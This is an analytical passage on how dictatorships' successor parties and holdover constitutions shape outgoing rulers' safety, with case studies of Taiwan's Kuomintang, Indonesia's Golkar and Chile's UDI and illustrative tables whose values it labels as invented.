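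Voters also compare the dictatorship with what came next. Mexico went through years of mediocre growth and a drug war that killed tens of thousands of people, and before the 2012 election, 43 percent of the public thought conditions had been better under the old PRI regime. Similarly, the political scientist Joshua Tucker found that within post-communist countries, successor parties did better in regions whose economies had done worse since the transition. An outgoing ruler cannot forecast this disillusionment, though, and should not rely on it for early protection, because it takes time to develop.

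The economy at the moment of transition is easier to observe. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found that regimes were more likely to produce viable successor parties if they left power outside an economic crisis (a shrinking economy or severe inflation). Voters remember such regimes more kindly, and the outgoing leaders have more say over the rules of the new democracy. Pinochet's regime, for example, ended with five years of growth averaging 6.2 percent.

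This finding is a problem for the idea of a party as an exit guarantee. Rulers usually consider leaving only when something threatens their power, and an economic crisis is one of the most common threats. But the crisis that makes staying more dangerous also reduces the votes their party can expect, which makes leaving more dangerous too. A ruler who fears a coup during an economic boom has much better prospects as a democratic politician than one who faces bread riots.

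Electoral rules affect how many seats a party gets for its votes. In Chile, each congressional district elected two members, and the leading ticket won both seats only if it got at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. In a race between two tickets, slightly more than a third of the vote was therefore enough to win one of the two seats. Rachel Beatty Riedl, who studied parties in Africa, argues that incumbents who are strong during the transition can impose rules that favour their successors. Favourable rules may therefore result partly from the party's strength, as well as contributing to its success.

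Opponents can also write rules, such as a ban on the former dictator running for office. In Venezuela, the main parties amended the constitution to stop the former dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez from running for president in 1973, and his party soon declined. Guatemala's constitution barred Ríos Montt from running in the 1990s, but his party won the presidency with another candidate and received more than 40 percent of the legislative vote. Such a ban does more harm to a party that depends on its founder's name than to one with other popular candidates.

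How a dictatorship governed the countryside can affect its successor party's vote for decades. Riedl found that African regimes which brought local "big men" into the ruling coalition, as Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana, tended to leave stronger parties because these notables could deliver votes after the transition. Benin's regime tried to replace them with new elites, and the displaced notables helped bring down its party. Herbert Kitschelt and Matthew Singer add that ruling parties from regimes lasting at least ten years tend to inherit larger organizations than short-lived ruling parties or reactive ones do. This gives a former ruling party such as Golkar an advantage over a new one such as the UDI, unless the new party can take over existing networks.

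Adrienne LeBas argues that strong opponents help a successor party survive, even though a ruler might hope for a weak and divided opposition. Strong opponents sharpen the division between the two sides, so voters identify more strongly with their party and politicians find it harder to defect. The former ruling parties of Ghana and Sierra Leone faced strong opponents and survived, while those of Kenya and Benin lacked such opponents and collapsed.

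LeBas's argument is more about whether a successor party survives than whether it wins. Strong opponents may keep the party together while beating it at every election, and they may then use their power to prosecute the former ruler. Still, the ruler most needs to avoid the party's collapse, so opponents who make collapse less likely may be worth having even if the party loses some votes to them.

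### From a base rate to an estimate for one party

A forecaster can combine this evidence in six steps:

1. Decide what the party has to achieve and by when. For a ruler who fears the loss of constitutional immunity, this might be more than a third of the seats in each of the first two parliaments.
2. Start with Loxton's counts. In 55 percent of countries a successor party won the top office, in 17 percent one passed the 10 percent threshold but never won that office, and in 28 percent none did either.
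3. Reduce the chance of winning office to allow for victories that would come too late.
4. Adjust for the regime's record, the state of the economy, the party's organization and its rivals. Count related factors only once, since a single economic crisis can spoil the regime's record and also weaken its control over the electoral rules.
5. Compare the result with any evidence of how people vote when they can safely vote against the regime.
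6. Convert the expected votes into seats under the rules that will probably apply.

Suppose a military regime wants to leave power during a recession. The table below applies steps two to four, using the values from the earlier example (70 for winning office, 40 for a strong opposition and −60 for collapse). It generously counts every party above 10 percent as a strong opposition and the rest as collapses. The sizes of the adjustments are invented.

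| Stage of the estimate | Wins office | Strong opposition | Collapses | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loxton's counts | 55% | 17% | 28% | 28.5 |
| After allowing for late returns | 30% | 42% | 28% | 21 |
| After allowing for the recession | 20% | 35% | 45% | 1 |

Leaving without a party was worth 0 in that example, so this party adds almost nothing. An adviser using only the base rate would have told the ruler that leaving was better if the chance of surviving in office was below 64 percent. With the adjustments, that threshold falls to just over 50 percent. Since the adjustments are matters of judgment, a careful adviser would also try other plausible ones and see whether the decision changes.

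The most common error in these forecasts is to treat votes won under dictatorship as real support. Coercion and fraud inflate those votes, and opposition supporters may stay at home because they see no point in voting. The party that Marcos founded in 1978 governed the Philippines until 1986, but it never did well in a legislative election afterward.

Chile's 1988 plebiscite on whether Pinochet should rule for another eight years was better evidence because it was relatively free. He lost, with 44 percent in favour. But even that figure measured support for Pinochet and his regime, and the UDI and RN then had to share that support. A leader can also be more popular than his party. Miller told Democracy Paradox that even if Putin won a free presidential election, his party might lose the legislature, where a retired ruler would need his party's votes.

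## Choosing when to give up power: Taiwan's Kuomintang and Indonesia's Golkar

Rulers often consider giving up power only in a crisis, after their party has lost many of its voters. They could instead hold free elections earlier, while the party can still win. Taiwan's Kuomintang (KMT) did this and won the island's first direct presidential election in 1996. Indonesia's Golkar faced its first free election a year after Suharto fell, and its share of the vote dropped from 75 to 22 percent.

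### Why a strong party might allow free elections

The political scientists Slater and Wong (2013) argue in *The Strength to Concede* that democracy requires a ruling party to hold fair elections, but not to lose them. Military rulers who democratize leave office, but a ruling party that gives up the certainty of winning may go on governing. Party officials who expect to win fairly may therefore lose little by democratizing, even though Geddes's observation that they want above all to hold office seemed to give them a reason to resist it.

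In *From Development to Democracy* (2022), Slater and Wong identify two kinds of confidence that rulers need before they will risk democratizing. Victory confidence is the expectation that the party will do well in free elections. Stability confidence is the expectation that the country will stay orderly once people can organize and vote freely. A party might have one without the other, for example if it were sure of 60 percent of the vote but feared that strikes or a separatist revolt would follow. According to Gammon's *Dictating democratisation* (2023), Slater and Wong think China's leaders cracked down on the protesters in 1989 because they lacked both.

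Both kinds of confidence usually come from a record of fast growth and a capable state. Growth gives the party something to campaign on and creates a middle class that tends to distrust untested challengers. Slater and Wong add in a 2012 essay that a popular ruling party's main weakness may be that nobody elected it, and that free elections would remove this weakness.

But a party at the height of its power has no reason to change anything. Slater and Wong therefore expect concessions in a "bittersweet spot", after a clear warning that the party has passed its peak but before its support has fallen far. Even then, the top leader has to decide to act. Slater and Wong do not think most party members need to benefit personally for the party to make concessions, because strong ruling parties leave such decisions to a few people.

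The invented example from earlier illustrates why timing matters. The table below keeps the example's values for each outcome and changes only the chances, which are also invented.

| Moment | Chance of surviving in office | Value of staying | Party wins / opposes / collapses | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 95% | 90 | 90% / 8% / 2% | 65 |
| After a warning | 80% | 60 | 85% / 12% / 3% | 62.5 |
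| In a crisis | 40% | −20 | 10% / 40% / 50% | −7 |

Leaving is better for the ruler than staying both after a warning and in a crisis, but a ruler who leaves after a warning gets far more than one who leaves in a crisis. After a warning, though, leaving is only slightly better than staying, and a ruler who put the chance of survival at 82 percent instead of 80 would stay. Waiting also keeps open the option of leaving next year, so delay is tempting even though the terms may be worse by then. This may be why few rulers leave early.

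### Recognizing the moment in advance

To identify the bittersweet spot, an observer must first estimate how the party would do in a free election. Slater and Wong's standard is that the party should expect a very large majority, perhaps with help from electoral boundaries it drew itself.

The observer then needs evidence that the party's strength has begun to decline. In their 2012 essay, Slater and Wong consider lost votes an especially clear sign, even when the election is unfair, because votes reflect what people think of the party. A single bad result may still be the fault of an unpopular leader. Economic shocks are harder to interpret because a government can blame them on foreigners. The kind of protest matters as well as its size. The most serious protests unite different classes, appeal to nationalism and question the party's right to rule, while milder ones attack only its policies.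 A powerful foreign ally can also provide a warning by threatening to withdraw its support unless the regime reforms.

The speed of decline matters too, because reform takes time. Suppose a party would beat its strongest rival by 30 points today and its lead is shrinking by 2 points a year. If it starts reforming now and the reforms take ten years, it will still be 10 points ahead at the first fully free election. If it waits five years to start, it will have no lead left by that election.

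A sceptic could object that the bittersweet spot is visible only in hindsight, since a historian can say that a party chose the right moment if it thrived after conceding and waited too long if it collapsed. The 2012 essay allows a partial test of this objection because it assessed countries where the outcome was still unknown.

Slater and Wong wrote that Singapore's People's Action Party was in the ideal position to concede and thrive. It had just won the 2011 election with 60 percent of the vote, its lowest share since independence. The party did not concede, and its vote share did not keep falling. It rose to 70 percent in 2015, fell to 61 percent in 2020 and recovered to 66 percent in 2025. Slater and Wong had not predicted that the party would concede, and they asked whether it would see the 2011 result as a strong enough signal. But relying on the strength of the signal makes their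 theory hard to refute, since anyone can explain a refusal to reform by saying the signal was too weak.

Their assessment of Malaysia has held up better. They argued that the ruling party, UMNO, had missed its best opportunity in 1998, when Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad repressed a reform movement. UMNO lost national power for the first time in 2018. As Gammon recounts, it later became a junior partner in a government led by Anwar Ibrahim, whom Mahathir had dismissed and prosecuted. Still, UMNO governed for twenty years after the supposed mistake. Mahathir retired in 2003 and returned as prime minister in 2018 at the head of the opposition, so he personally lost little by refusing reform.

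The objection is therefore partly right. Observers can measure a party's strength and notice a warning at the time, but they cannot reliably tell a temporary dip from the start of a decline, so a ruler who waits until the decline is certain will probably wait too long.

### The Kuomintang's early concession

The Kuomintang governed mainland China from 1928 until the Communists defeated it in 1949, then ruled Taiwan as a dictatorship for about forty years. Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) quotes Slater and Wong's view that no imminent threat to the party's power forced it to concede. But there had been several warnings. The United States moved its diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979, a Taiwanese-nationalist opposition was growing, and the party's electoral dominance began to weaken in the early 1980s despite repression and heavily biased electoral boundaries.

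In September 1986, opposition politicians founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), although the law banned new parties. President Chiang Ching-kuo did not arrest them, and he lifted martial law the next year. After he died in January 1988, his successor, Lee Teng-hui, continued the reforms. In 1991, Lee's government retired the legislators who had held their seats since the 1940s and ended the emergency provisions that had suspended parts of the constitution. Voters elected a full legislature in 1992. In 1996, they chose the president directly for the first time, and Lee won with 54 percent of the vote.

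The Kuomintang was therefore in office for all ten years of the reforms, and could decide their order and test its support before the presidency was at stake. It lost the presidency in 2000 mainly because it split. James Soong, a former Kuomintang governor, ran as an independent and got 37 percent of the vote, while the party's official candidate got 23. Chen Shui-bian of the DPP won with 39 percent. In 2008, a more united Kuomintang took the presidency back with 58 percent.

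The DPP has won every presidential election since 2016, but the Kuomintang remains its main rival. In 2024, the Kuomintang won 52 of the 113 seats in the legislature, one more than the DPP. In the local elections of 28 November 2026, it won 11 of the 22 top posts, down from 14 four years earlier, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). The DPP doubled its total to 10 and won the overall vote by 48.0 percent to 46.9, though court recounts in two counties could still change the number of posts each party holds. The Kuomintang kept Taipei, whose mayor, Chiang Wan-an, is a possible presidential candidate. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat* (2026) warned that local elections are a poor guide to the 2028 presidential vote.

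Slater and Wong treat Taiwan as their clearest case of a ruling party choosing reform, but Gammon asks whether such regimes chose it or were forced into it. Protesters in Taiwan were demanding reform, and repression might have provoked greater unrest. The Kuomintang still had a choice, because it controlled the army and the police and had suppressed protests before, but reform may have looked attractive partly because repression was becoming riskier.

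The outcome was good for most of the old elite. Kuomintang politicians kept winning office, none of the party's leaders stood trial for the political killings of the martial-law period, and the party kept its businesses for years. But Chiang Ching-kuo died in office, so he never needed the party to protect him in retirement.

### Golkar under Suharto

The Indonesian army set up Golkar in 1964 as an alliance of organizations opposed to the Communist Party. Suharto, who took power over the next two years, had no party of his own, so he had his aide Ali Murtopo turn the alliance into an electoral organization. Civil servants voted for Golkar to show their loyalty, and soldiers and gangs intimidated its opponents. After 1973, the regime allowed only two other parties. Golkar won at least 62 percent of the vote in each of the six elections under Suharto between 1971 and 1997.

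Suharto controlled Golkar from above. From 1978, he headed an executive board that could overrule the party's chairman. Almost all the party's chairmen were army officers until 1993, when a civilian, Harmoko, took over. But Golkar also had branches across the country and close ties to village leaders, and it could claim some credit for three decades of falling poverty.

*Dictators Never Die* (Tyson and Nawawi, 2022) describes Suharto as a president with no exit strategy. When he turned 70 in 1991, he had no obvious successor, and Indonesia had no tested procedure for choosing one. Golkar's vote fell from 73 percent in 1987 to 68 percent in 1992, then rose to 75 percent in 1997, its best result ever. Within a year, the regime had collapsed. A drop like the one in 1992 is less useful as a warning when the regime controls the election, because officials who fear the next result can work harder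 to produce a good one.

### The collapse of 1998 and the early elections

The Asian financial crisis reached Indonesia in the second half of 1997. The currency crashed, prices rose and students protested. In May 1998, riots spread through Jakarta and other cities. Harmoko, who had urged Suharto in 1997 to carry on as president, was now speaker of parliament and called on him to resign. Military leaders and other members of the elite also distanced themselves from Suharto, who resigned on 21 May.

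His vice president, B.J. Habibie, took over and promised to rewrite the electoral laws. That November, he scheduled the first free election for 7 June 1999, as IFES's *AAEA Election Observation Report, Indonesia 1999* recounts. Slater and Wong count this as a concession from strength, though they admit Indonesia is their most controversial case. In their book, they class the old regime as only moderately strong, according to Hanelt's review (2023).

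Golkar acted late by the definition of the bittersweet spot, since a warning had already passed, the economy was in ruins and the ruler had fallen. Slater and Wong seem to include the case partly because Golkar later did well, which is the kind of reasoning their critics object to. Gammon thinks the unrest made major change almost inevitable by May 1998, but he calls the reforms that followed an "inside job" managed by members of the old regime.

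An early election probably helped Golkar, because most of the 48 parties that took part were new and had little time to organize. At a congress in July 1998, Golkar held its first competitive election for chairman. Akbar Tandjung, a civilian minister and former student leader, beat General Edi Sudrajat by 17 votes to 10. Akbar replaced the executive board with an advisory board that had much less authority. This removed Suharto's formal means of control over the party.

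### Golkar's results from 1997 to 2024

| Election | Share of votes | Elected seats | Share of elected seats | Position afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 74.5% | 325 of 425 | 76% | Ruling party |
| 1999 | 22.5% | 120 of 462 | 26% | In government |
| 2004 | 21.6% | 128 of 550 | 23% | In government |
| 2009 | 14.5% | 106 of 560 | 19% | In government |
| 2014 | 14.8% | 91 of 560 | 16% | Opposition, then in government from 2016 |
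| 2019 | 12.3% | 85 of 575 | 15% | In government |
| 2024 | 15.3% | 102 of 580 | 18% | In government |

In the first free election, Golkar kept less than a third of its 1997 vote share. It still came second, and it won a larger share of seats than of votes because it was strongest outside Java, where a seat took fewer votes to win.

In *Bloodied but unbowed* (2005), the political scientist Dirk Tomsa explained why Golkar had survived. The party had recruited powerful local families, and many villagers in eastern Indonesia followed their advice at elections. In South Sulawesi, members of the Yasin Limpo family held Golkar seats at every level from the district to the national parliament. Few such families changed sides after Suharto fell, because they still thought Golkar was the best route to office. The party also had some appeal of its own there, because farmers' living standards had risen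 steadily under Suharto and fallen afterward, and many voters thought the other large parties cared mainly about Java.

But these networks could move to other parties. In 2004, ballot papers carried candidates' names and photographs for the first time, so popular local figures no longer needed Golkar's symbol, and smaller parties offered them the top places on their lists. Zainal Abidin, a popular former district head, accepted one of these offers. His new party won 11 percent in the district of Gowa, and Golkar fell to 36 percent, its worst result there.

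Golkar became the largest party in parliament in 2004, although its share of the vote had slipped since 1999. Tomsa warned that it owed its position to the weakness of its rivals, and he was proved right in 2009, when its share fell by a third. The party declined again in 2019 but recovered in 2024 with the help of well-known provincial politicians it had recruited.

### Influence without the presidency

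Since Suharto's fall, Golkar has never won the presidency with a candidate from its own ranks. Its nominee in 2004, General Wiranto, won 22 percent and missed the runoff. In 2009, its chairman, Jusuf Kalla, won 12 percent and came last of three. Since then, it has supported candidates from other parties.

Yet every president since 1999 has appointed Golkar ministers. Many parties win seats in Indonesia's parliament, so presidents usually lack a majority and need partners. Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono's party, for example, won only 7 percent of the vote in 2004, while Golkar had 128 seats. Golkar had backed his opponent in the runoff, but Kalla, who had been Yudhoyono's running mate against the party's wishes, became its chairman that December and brought it over to the government's side. Tomsa reports that one delegate cheerfully predicted, "tomorrow we will get money". In 2014 the party backed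 the losing candidate, Prabowo Subianto, but two years later it joined President Joko Widodo's government.

Golkar also held powerful posts in parliament. According to The Jakarta Post's *Golkar's art of survival* (2024), it took the speakership in 1999 although Megawati Sukarnoputri's party, the PDI-P, had won the election. It took the post again in 2014, after the parties that lost the presidential race changed the law that would have given it to the PDI-P. Between 1999 and 2004, Golkar helped amend the constitution, make Abdurrahman Wahid president and then remove him.

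Presidents have gained influence over Golkar in return, because a party that depends on cabinet posts needs a chairman the president will accept. In 2024, Widodo, an outsider, had a stake in the struggle over the party's leadership, as did two former chairmen, Kalla and the businessman Aburizal Bakrie, according to Indonesia at Melbourne's *Golkar powerbrokers jostle for control of Indonesia's second largest party*. The chairman resigned that August, and Bahlil Lahadalia, a minister in Widodo's cabinet, replaced him unopposed.

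### What happened to Suharto and his family

Golkar did little for Suharto when he most needed help. In November 1998, the People's Consultative Assembly, which Golkar still dominated, passed a decree against corruption that named him. In August 2000, prosecutors charged him with embezzling about 570 million dollars through charitable foundations he controlled. Judges dismissed the case the next month because he was too ill to stand trial, and the attorney general dropped it for good in 2006. No court tried him for the anti-communist purge of 1965 and 1966, in which at least 500,000 people died.

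Suharto's illness therefore protected him more directly than any party did. Judges and prosecutors may have welcomed a medical reason to avoid the trial, and the continued power of people from his regime probably made them more cautious. But Suharto could not have counted on this protection in advance. Tyson and Nawawi describe him as relatively isolated in his last decade, occupied largely with illness, religion and defending his family's wealth. When he died in January 2008, Yudhoyono declared a week of national mourning and attended the state funeral.

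Suharto's children kept much of their money but lost some of their protection. At least 250 companies had links to the family by the end of his rule. His youngest son, Tommy, went to prison for ordering the murder of a judge who had convicted him of corruption, and was released in 2006. In 2021, Widodo's government seized 124 hectares of land from Tommy's car company over debts from the financial crisis. It also took over a large cultural park in Jakarta that the family had run for decades.

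The family also tried to return to politics through parties of its own. In 2002, Suharto's eldest daughter, Tutut, joined a new party with other Golkar members who thought Golkar had abandoned her father. It won little support in 2004. Tommy's Berkarya Party won 2.1 percent in 2019, too little for a seat in parliament. His sister Titiek, who had sat in parliament for Golkar, left to join Berkarya and lost her seat. The family could pay for a campaign, but the Suharto name attracted few voters without a larger party behind it.

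Suharto's reputation recovered later. In June 2021, Tyson and Nawawi attended a private event for the centenary of his birth, along with senior Golkar politicians and Prabowo, the former husband of Suharto's daughter Titiek. They expected a Prabowo presidency to help restore Suharto's legacy. In September 2024, a month before Prabowo took office, the Consultative Assembly declared its 1998 reference to Suharto closed, after a request from Golkar. In November 2025, almost 18 years after Suharto's death, Prabowo named him a national hero, an honour Golkar had lobbied for.

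### The parties that former Golkar figures founded

Golkar's losing factions often started their own parties. Edi Sudrajat left after Akbar defeated him. Wiranto decided not to run for president again without a party of his own, so he resigned in 2006 and founded Hanura. The media owner Surya Paloh founded NasDem after losing the contest for chairman in 2009.

The most successful of these parties is Gerindra. Prabowo had commanded Indonesia's special forces under Suharto, and the army dismissed him in 1998 over the abduction of activists. He came last in the contest for Golkar's presidential nomination in 2004, left the party in 2008 and used Gerindra to run for president. He lost in 2014 and 2019, then won in 2024 with 59 percent of the vote and Golkar's support. Prabowo founded Gerindra ten years after the transition, which is probably too late for it to count as a successor party by Loxton's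 rules. Counted that way, Indonesia's successor party has never won the presidency, even though Suharto's former son-in-law now holds it.

Golkar lost votes because of these departures. In the 2009 election, Gerindra and Hanura together won just over 8 percent, slightly more than the 7 points Golkar lost, although many of its former voters probably moved to Yudhoyono's party. The splits mattered less for the old elite as a group. Golkar, Gerindra and NasDem together won 257 of parliament's 580 seats in 2024, or 44 percent. A politician from the old regime who lost a fight inside Golkar could continue his career in another party if he had money or a following.

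### What Golkar protected, and for whom

At the end of 2026, Golkar is still the second-largest party in parliament, but it remains a junior partner in Prabowo's government. It gained 17 seats in 2024 and became the largest party in his expected coalition, yet it failed to win the top post in either parliament or the Consultative Assembly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Golkar's influence in question after losing House, MPR speakerships* (2024). In October 2026, Bahlil said that the party had not been born to make its chairman president, according to Nugraha's *Bahlil* (2026).

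A few weeks later, a deputy chairman alleged that someone was trying to remove Bahlil (Al Fiqri, 2026, *Golkar Sinyalir Ada Operasi Lengserkan Bahlil dari Kursi Ketua Umum*). At the party's anniversary celebration on 29 November, Bahlil set a target of second place in the 2029 election and openly asked Prabowo for help winning more seats. He called himself the president's pupil and assistant (Evandio, 2026, *Bahlil Bidik Golkar Jadi Partai Nomor Dua pada Pemilu 2029*). Golkar also came second in 2024, so he was apparently not aiming for first place.

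The politicians and local families who stayed in Golkar gained most from its survival. They kept their seats, ministries and access to government money, and sometimes escaped punishment. Akbar remained speaker of parliament after a court convicted him of corruption in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2004. But a later chairman, Setya Novanto, went to prison for corruption even while Golkar was in government.

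Habibie gained less, even though he called the free election. When he sought a full term in October 1999, the Consultative Assembly rejected his report on his time in office, and some Golkar members voted with his opponents. He withdrew and retired without facing trial. Suharto gained least during his lifetime. He left office because his allies abandoned him, not because he trusted Golkar to protect him. They could abandon him more easily because they could expect a future without him.

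The Kuomintang won 54 percent of the vote in Taiwan's 1996 presidential election, while Golkar won 22 percent in Indonesia's 1999 parliamentary election. Conceding early probably explains only part of this gap of about 30 percentage points, because the elections were of different types and the Kuomintang also had a stronger organization, a richer country and no economic collapse to explain. Neither case is good evidence that a dictator can retire safely under his party's protection, since Chiang died before retiring and Suharto's party had turned against him by the time he left.

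## Adding legal protections: the UDI and Chile's 1980 constitution

Golkar outlived Suharto's rule but did little to protect him. Rulers who fear that their party will abandon them too can write protections into law before they leave, so that their safety does not depend only on the loyalty of former allies. Pinochet's regime went further than most in doing this. Chile kept the 1980 constitution after its return to democracy, and the constitution's main author, Jaime Guzmán, also founded the UDI.

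### How a party and a constitution protect each other

A holdover constitution is one that a dictatorship wrote and the following democracy kept. It may give old-regime actors reserved powers, meaning posts, seats or vetoes that they hold without winning elections. Its electoral rules may also favour their party. But these protections last only as long as the old elite has enough legislators to block amendments.

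Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, a constitutional amendment needs 60 votes, and 35 percent of voters support the old regime's party. If seats matched votes, the party's opponents would hold 65 seats and could amend the constitution. But if the outgoing regime appoints ten members and voters elect the other 90, the opponents win 58 or 59 seats, just short of the 60 they need. They cannot abolish the appointed seats either, because that would also take an amendment.

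In this example, neither the party nor the appointees could block an amendment alone. The protection also depends on the party keeping its share of the vote. If that share fell to 30 percent, the opponents would win 63 seats and could remove every protection in a single session.

Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why a democratic government might respect rules that a dictatorship imposed on it. It is hard to assemble a coalition large enough to change them. When the rules are clear and written down, officers and other members of the old elite can also see when someone has broken them, which makes it easier to resist together. And a government that ignores the laws it dislikes gives other people an excuse to ignore the laws it needs. Meanwhile, the old elite can use its early advantages to gain more, for example by redrawing electoral districts or financing friendly media.

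### How much a holdover constitution lowers the risk of punishment

Albertus and Menaldo tested the idea on the 113 outgoing leaders in their data. Fifty-four handed power to a democracy that kept a constitution made under dictatorship, and 59 to a democracy that wrote its own constitution or went back to an earlier democratic one. Within a year of leaving office, 5 of the 54 (9 percent) had suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 14 of the 59 (24 percent). The article reports 4 and 12 percent because it divides both counts by all 113 leaders.

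None of the five lost his life, but one was Slobodan Milošević of Serbia, who went to prison in 2001 despite a holdover constitution.

In the simplest statistical model, a holdover constitution lowered the chance of punishment by 15 percentage points, which matches the raw gap. The estimate rose to 19 points when Albertus and Menaldo controlled for income, growth, civil war and the leader's record in international conflicts. The result also held when they controlled for how the leader had taken power, how long he had ruled and what type of regime he had led. In a separate test, leaders who left a holdover constitution lived longer after losing office.

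Some of the 113 rulers were unlikely to be jailed whatever their constitution. The dataset treats countries with a restricted franchise as undemocratic, so it counts William Gladstone as an outgoing British autocrat and prime ministers of Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark as rulers protected by holdover constitutions. Dropping these five leaves 5 of 50 against 14 of 58, so the gap hardly changes.

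The small number of punishments is a bigger worry. If three more leaders with holdover constitutions had gone to prison and three fewer leaders without them had been punished, the gap would have been 4 points instead of 15.

### The problem of strong dictators

A dictator powerful enough to impose a constitution on his successors may also be powerful enough to stay out of prison without one. Simply comparing dictators who imposed constitutions with those who didn't would then make the constitution appear to provide protection that came from the dictator's own power.

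Albertus and Menaldo tried to deal with this by using instrumental variables, which must affect whether a democracy keeps the old constitution but have no other connection with what happens to the ruler. The first was an index of how long the country had had an organized state, since a constitutional process should be easier to run in an old state. The second was whether the dictatorship had a legislature with real power over the executive, since such a body could help the regime control a constituent assembly.

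They first used these two variables, together with their controls, to predict which democracies would have a holdover constitution. Moving from the youngest states to the oldest raised the predicted chance by 65 percentage points, and an effective legislature raised it by 21. They then used the predicted constitutions in place of the actual ones and found that they were associated with less punishment in every version of the model.

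The method works only if old states and effective legislatures protect former dictators solely through holdover constitutions, which is hard to believe. Old states may have more professional courts and calmer politics. A legislature that could restrain a dictator may be full of people who can later protect him, whatever constitution is in force. Albertus and Menaldo answer that some strong rulers without holdover constitutions were punished, such as Marcos, while some weak ones with them were not, such as Habibie in Indonesia. These examples show that a leader's strength doesn't determine whether he is punished, but they don't rule out a separate effect of state age or legislative effectiveness.

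They also ran a statistical test of whether the two instruments give compatible estimates. The instruments passed, but two instruments biased in the same direction can give compatible estimates that are both wrong.

The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. In the linear models, the holdover constitution lowered the probability of punishment by 0.91 to 1.44. A probability cannot fall by more than 1, and since only 24 percent of the leaders without such a constitution were punished in the main sample, even perfect protection could have lowered that rate by only 24 percentage points. These models support at most the claim that the effect is negative. The 15-point difference is more believable, but part of it probably reflects the strength of the dictators.

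### What the constitutions changed

Albertus and Menaldo then compared democracies since the Second World War. Those with holdover constitutions were 22 percentage points more likely than the others to use proportional representation, 15 points more likely to have a right-wing party in charge of the executive, and 34 points less likely to let voters directly elect both the mayor and the local council. Their armed forces were also about a third larger relative to population.

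Proportional representation helps an outgoing elite because its allies may govern if they do well in elections and still have enough seats to obstruct if they do badly. When prosecutors in Bulgaria charged the former communist leader Andrei Lukanov with corruption, his party held only 44 percent of the seats in parliament, but it got the government to drop the charges. However, Albertus and Menaldo's comparison does not measure how much any of these features protected former rulers, and a country with a large army and appointed mayors could still put its old dictator on trial.

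Some dictators leave power without such a constitution. Albertus and Menaldo point out that rulers can easily lose control of the process. A caretaker government may break the agreement, hardliners may stage a coup against a ruler they think is selling them out, or early concessions may prompt mass protests for a better deal. Holdover constitutions are still common. Loxton and Power (2021), in *Introducing Authoritarian Diasporas*, cite later work by Albertus and Menaldo which found that 66 percent of new democracies between 1800 and 2006 inherited a constitution designed under dictatorship, in transitions that the outgoing elite dominated.

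### South Africa's temporary guarantees

Temporary legal protections can make a handover acceptable. South Africa's 1993 constitution, which the white-minority government negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC), set up a Government of National Unity from 1994 to 1999. The National Party, which had run the apartheid state, would sit in a cabinet that would try to decide by consensus. A sunset clause protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants from replacement under the new government. White and other minority groups also got a veto over some local policies, and provinces could write their own constitutions.

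These terms suited people who mainly feared the first few years. A 50-year-old official whose job was protected until the new government had settled in might reach his pension without trouble. The ANC knew that the power-sharing would expire. During the 1994 campaign, Nelson Mandela told crowds that life would not change dramatically overnight and that they would need patience.

The National Party fared worse than the people it had protected. It lost votes steadily under a new name, and what was left of it merged into the ANC in 2005. By then the old elite had other sources of influence. Albertus and Menaldo quote an assessment that largely the same people still owned the key industries and held the judiciary and the top civil service posts. Temporary guarantees are less suitable for a ruler who fears a murder trial, because the evidence may still exist after they expire.

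### Jaime Guzmán's constitution and his party

Guzmán taught law at the Catholic University in Santiago, where he had led a right-wing student movement, the gremialistas, against the socialist government of Salvador Allende. After the coup of 1973 he became Pinochet's most influential civilian adviser and wrote many of his speeches. He also dominated the commission that drafted the new constitution. He wanted a "protected democracy" in which voters would choose governments but Marxist parties would be illegal and unelected bodies would oversee elected ones. The regime had the text approved in an unfree plebiscite in 1980. The constitution gave Pinochet eight more years in power, after which voters would accept or reject a candidate chosen by the military junta.

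Guzmán's followers also took over much of the administration. They ran ministries, the national planning agency and a youth secretariat with branches in most municipalities. Many became appointed mayors, and the UDI later inherited their patronage networks. Mayors had many benefits to distribute because the regime had moved much of health, education, housing and poverty relief to the municipalities.

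The UDI came out of a quarrel inside the regime. In 1982, Chile fell into one of the worst economic crises in its history, and mass protests began in May 1983. That August, Pinochet made a traditional conservative politician, Sergio Onofre Jarpa, interior minister and let him open talks with the opposition. Jarpa pushed the gremialistas out of senior posts. They feared that he would bargain away the constitution, and they founded the UDI on 24 September.

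The UDI was founded partly to protect the 1980 constitution from the dictatorship that created it. The party offered the government "reasoned support and independent judgment". When Pinochet began to claim that the constitution guaranteed him sixteen years in power instead of eight, the UDI rejected his reading. Guzmán's party was an awkward ally for Pinochet because it would defend him only as long as that helped the institutions it believed in.

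The UDI also set out to win poor voters, whom the Chilean right had largely neglected. Its organizers admired the Communist Party's discipline and copied its system of small local cells. They knocked on doors in Santiago's shantytowns, choosing some with the strongest Communist reputations, and looked for people whom neighbours already followed. They gave out food and blankets, and could explain how to get a housing subsidy because colleagues had designed the regime's social programmes. By 1986, the party had about 190 neighbourhood committees in the capital.

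Much of the UDI's organizing depended on the dictatorship. Parties were still illegal, but the authorities tolerated this one. Jarpa had left many gremialista mayors in place, including those of Santiago and Valparaíso, and they helped the organizers. Of the 14 deputies the UDI elected in 1989, ten had been mayors under military rule.

### The plebiscite of 1988 and the reforms of 1989

The UDI merged with Jarpa's supporters and another conservative group in 1987 to form National Renewal (RN), but the merger lasted little more than a year. RN expelled Guzmán in April 1988, and most of his followers left with him. The factions had disagreed about whether Pinochet should be the regime's candidate in the coming plebiscite. Guzmán wanted him because he thought the constitution would survive only if Pinochet stayed to see it put into practice.

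Pinochet lost the plebiscite of 5 October with 44 percent of the vote. He considered staying in power by force, but the other junta members refused to support him. The air force commander, General Fernando Matthei, told reporters that night that the opposition had won.

The constitution remained in force after the defeat, and under its timetable a competitive election would follow in December 1989 and a handover in March 1990. The opposition alliance, the Concertación, had just beaten Pinochet under his own rules, and it chose to negotiate changes to them, mainly with RN, rather than refuse to take part. The two sides agreed to increase the number of elected senators, weaken a military-dominated security council, replace the ban on Marxist parties with a ban on parties that promoted violence, and make later amendments somewhat easier. Voters approved the package in another plebiscite.

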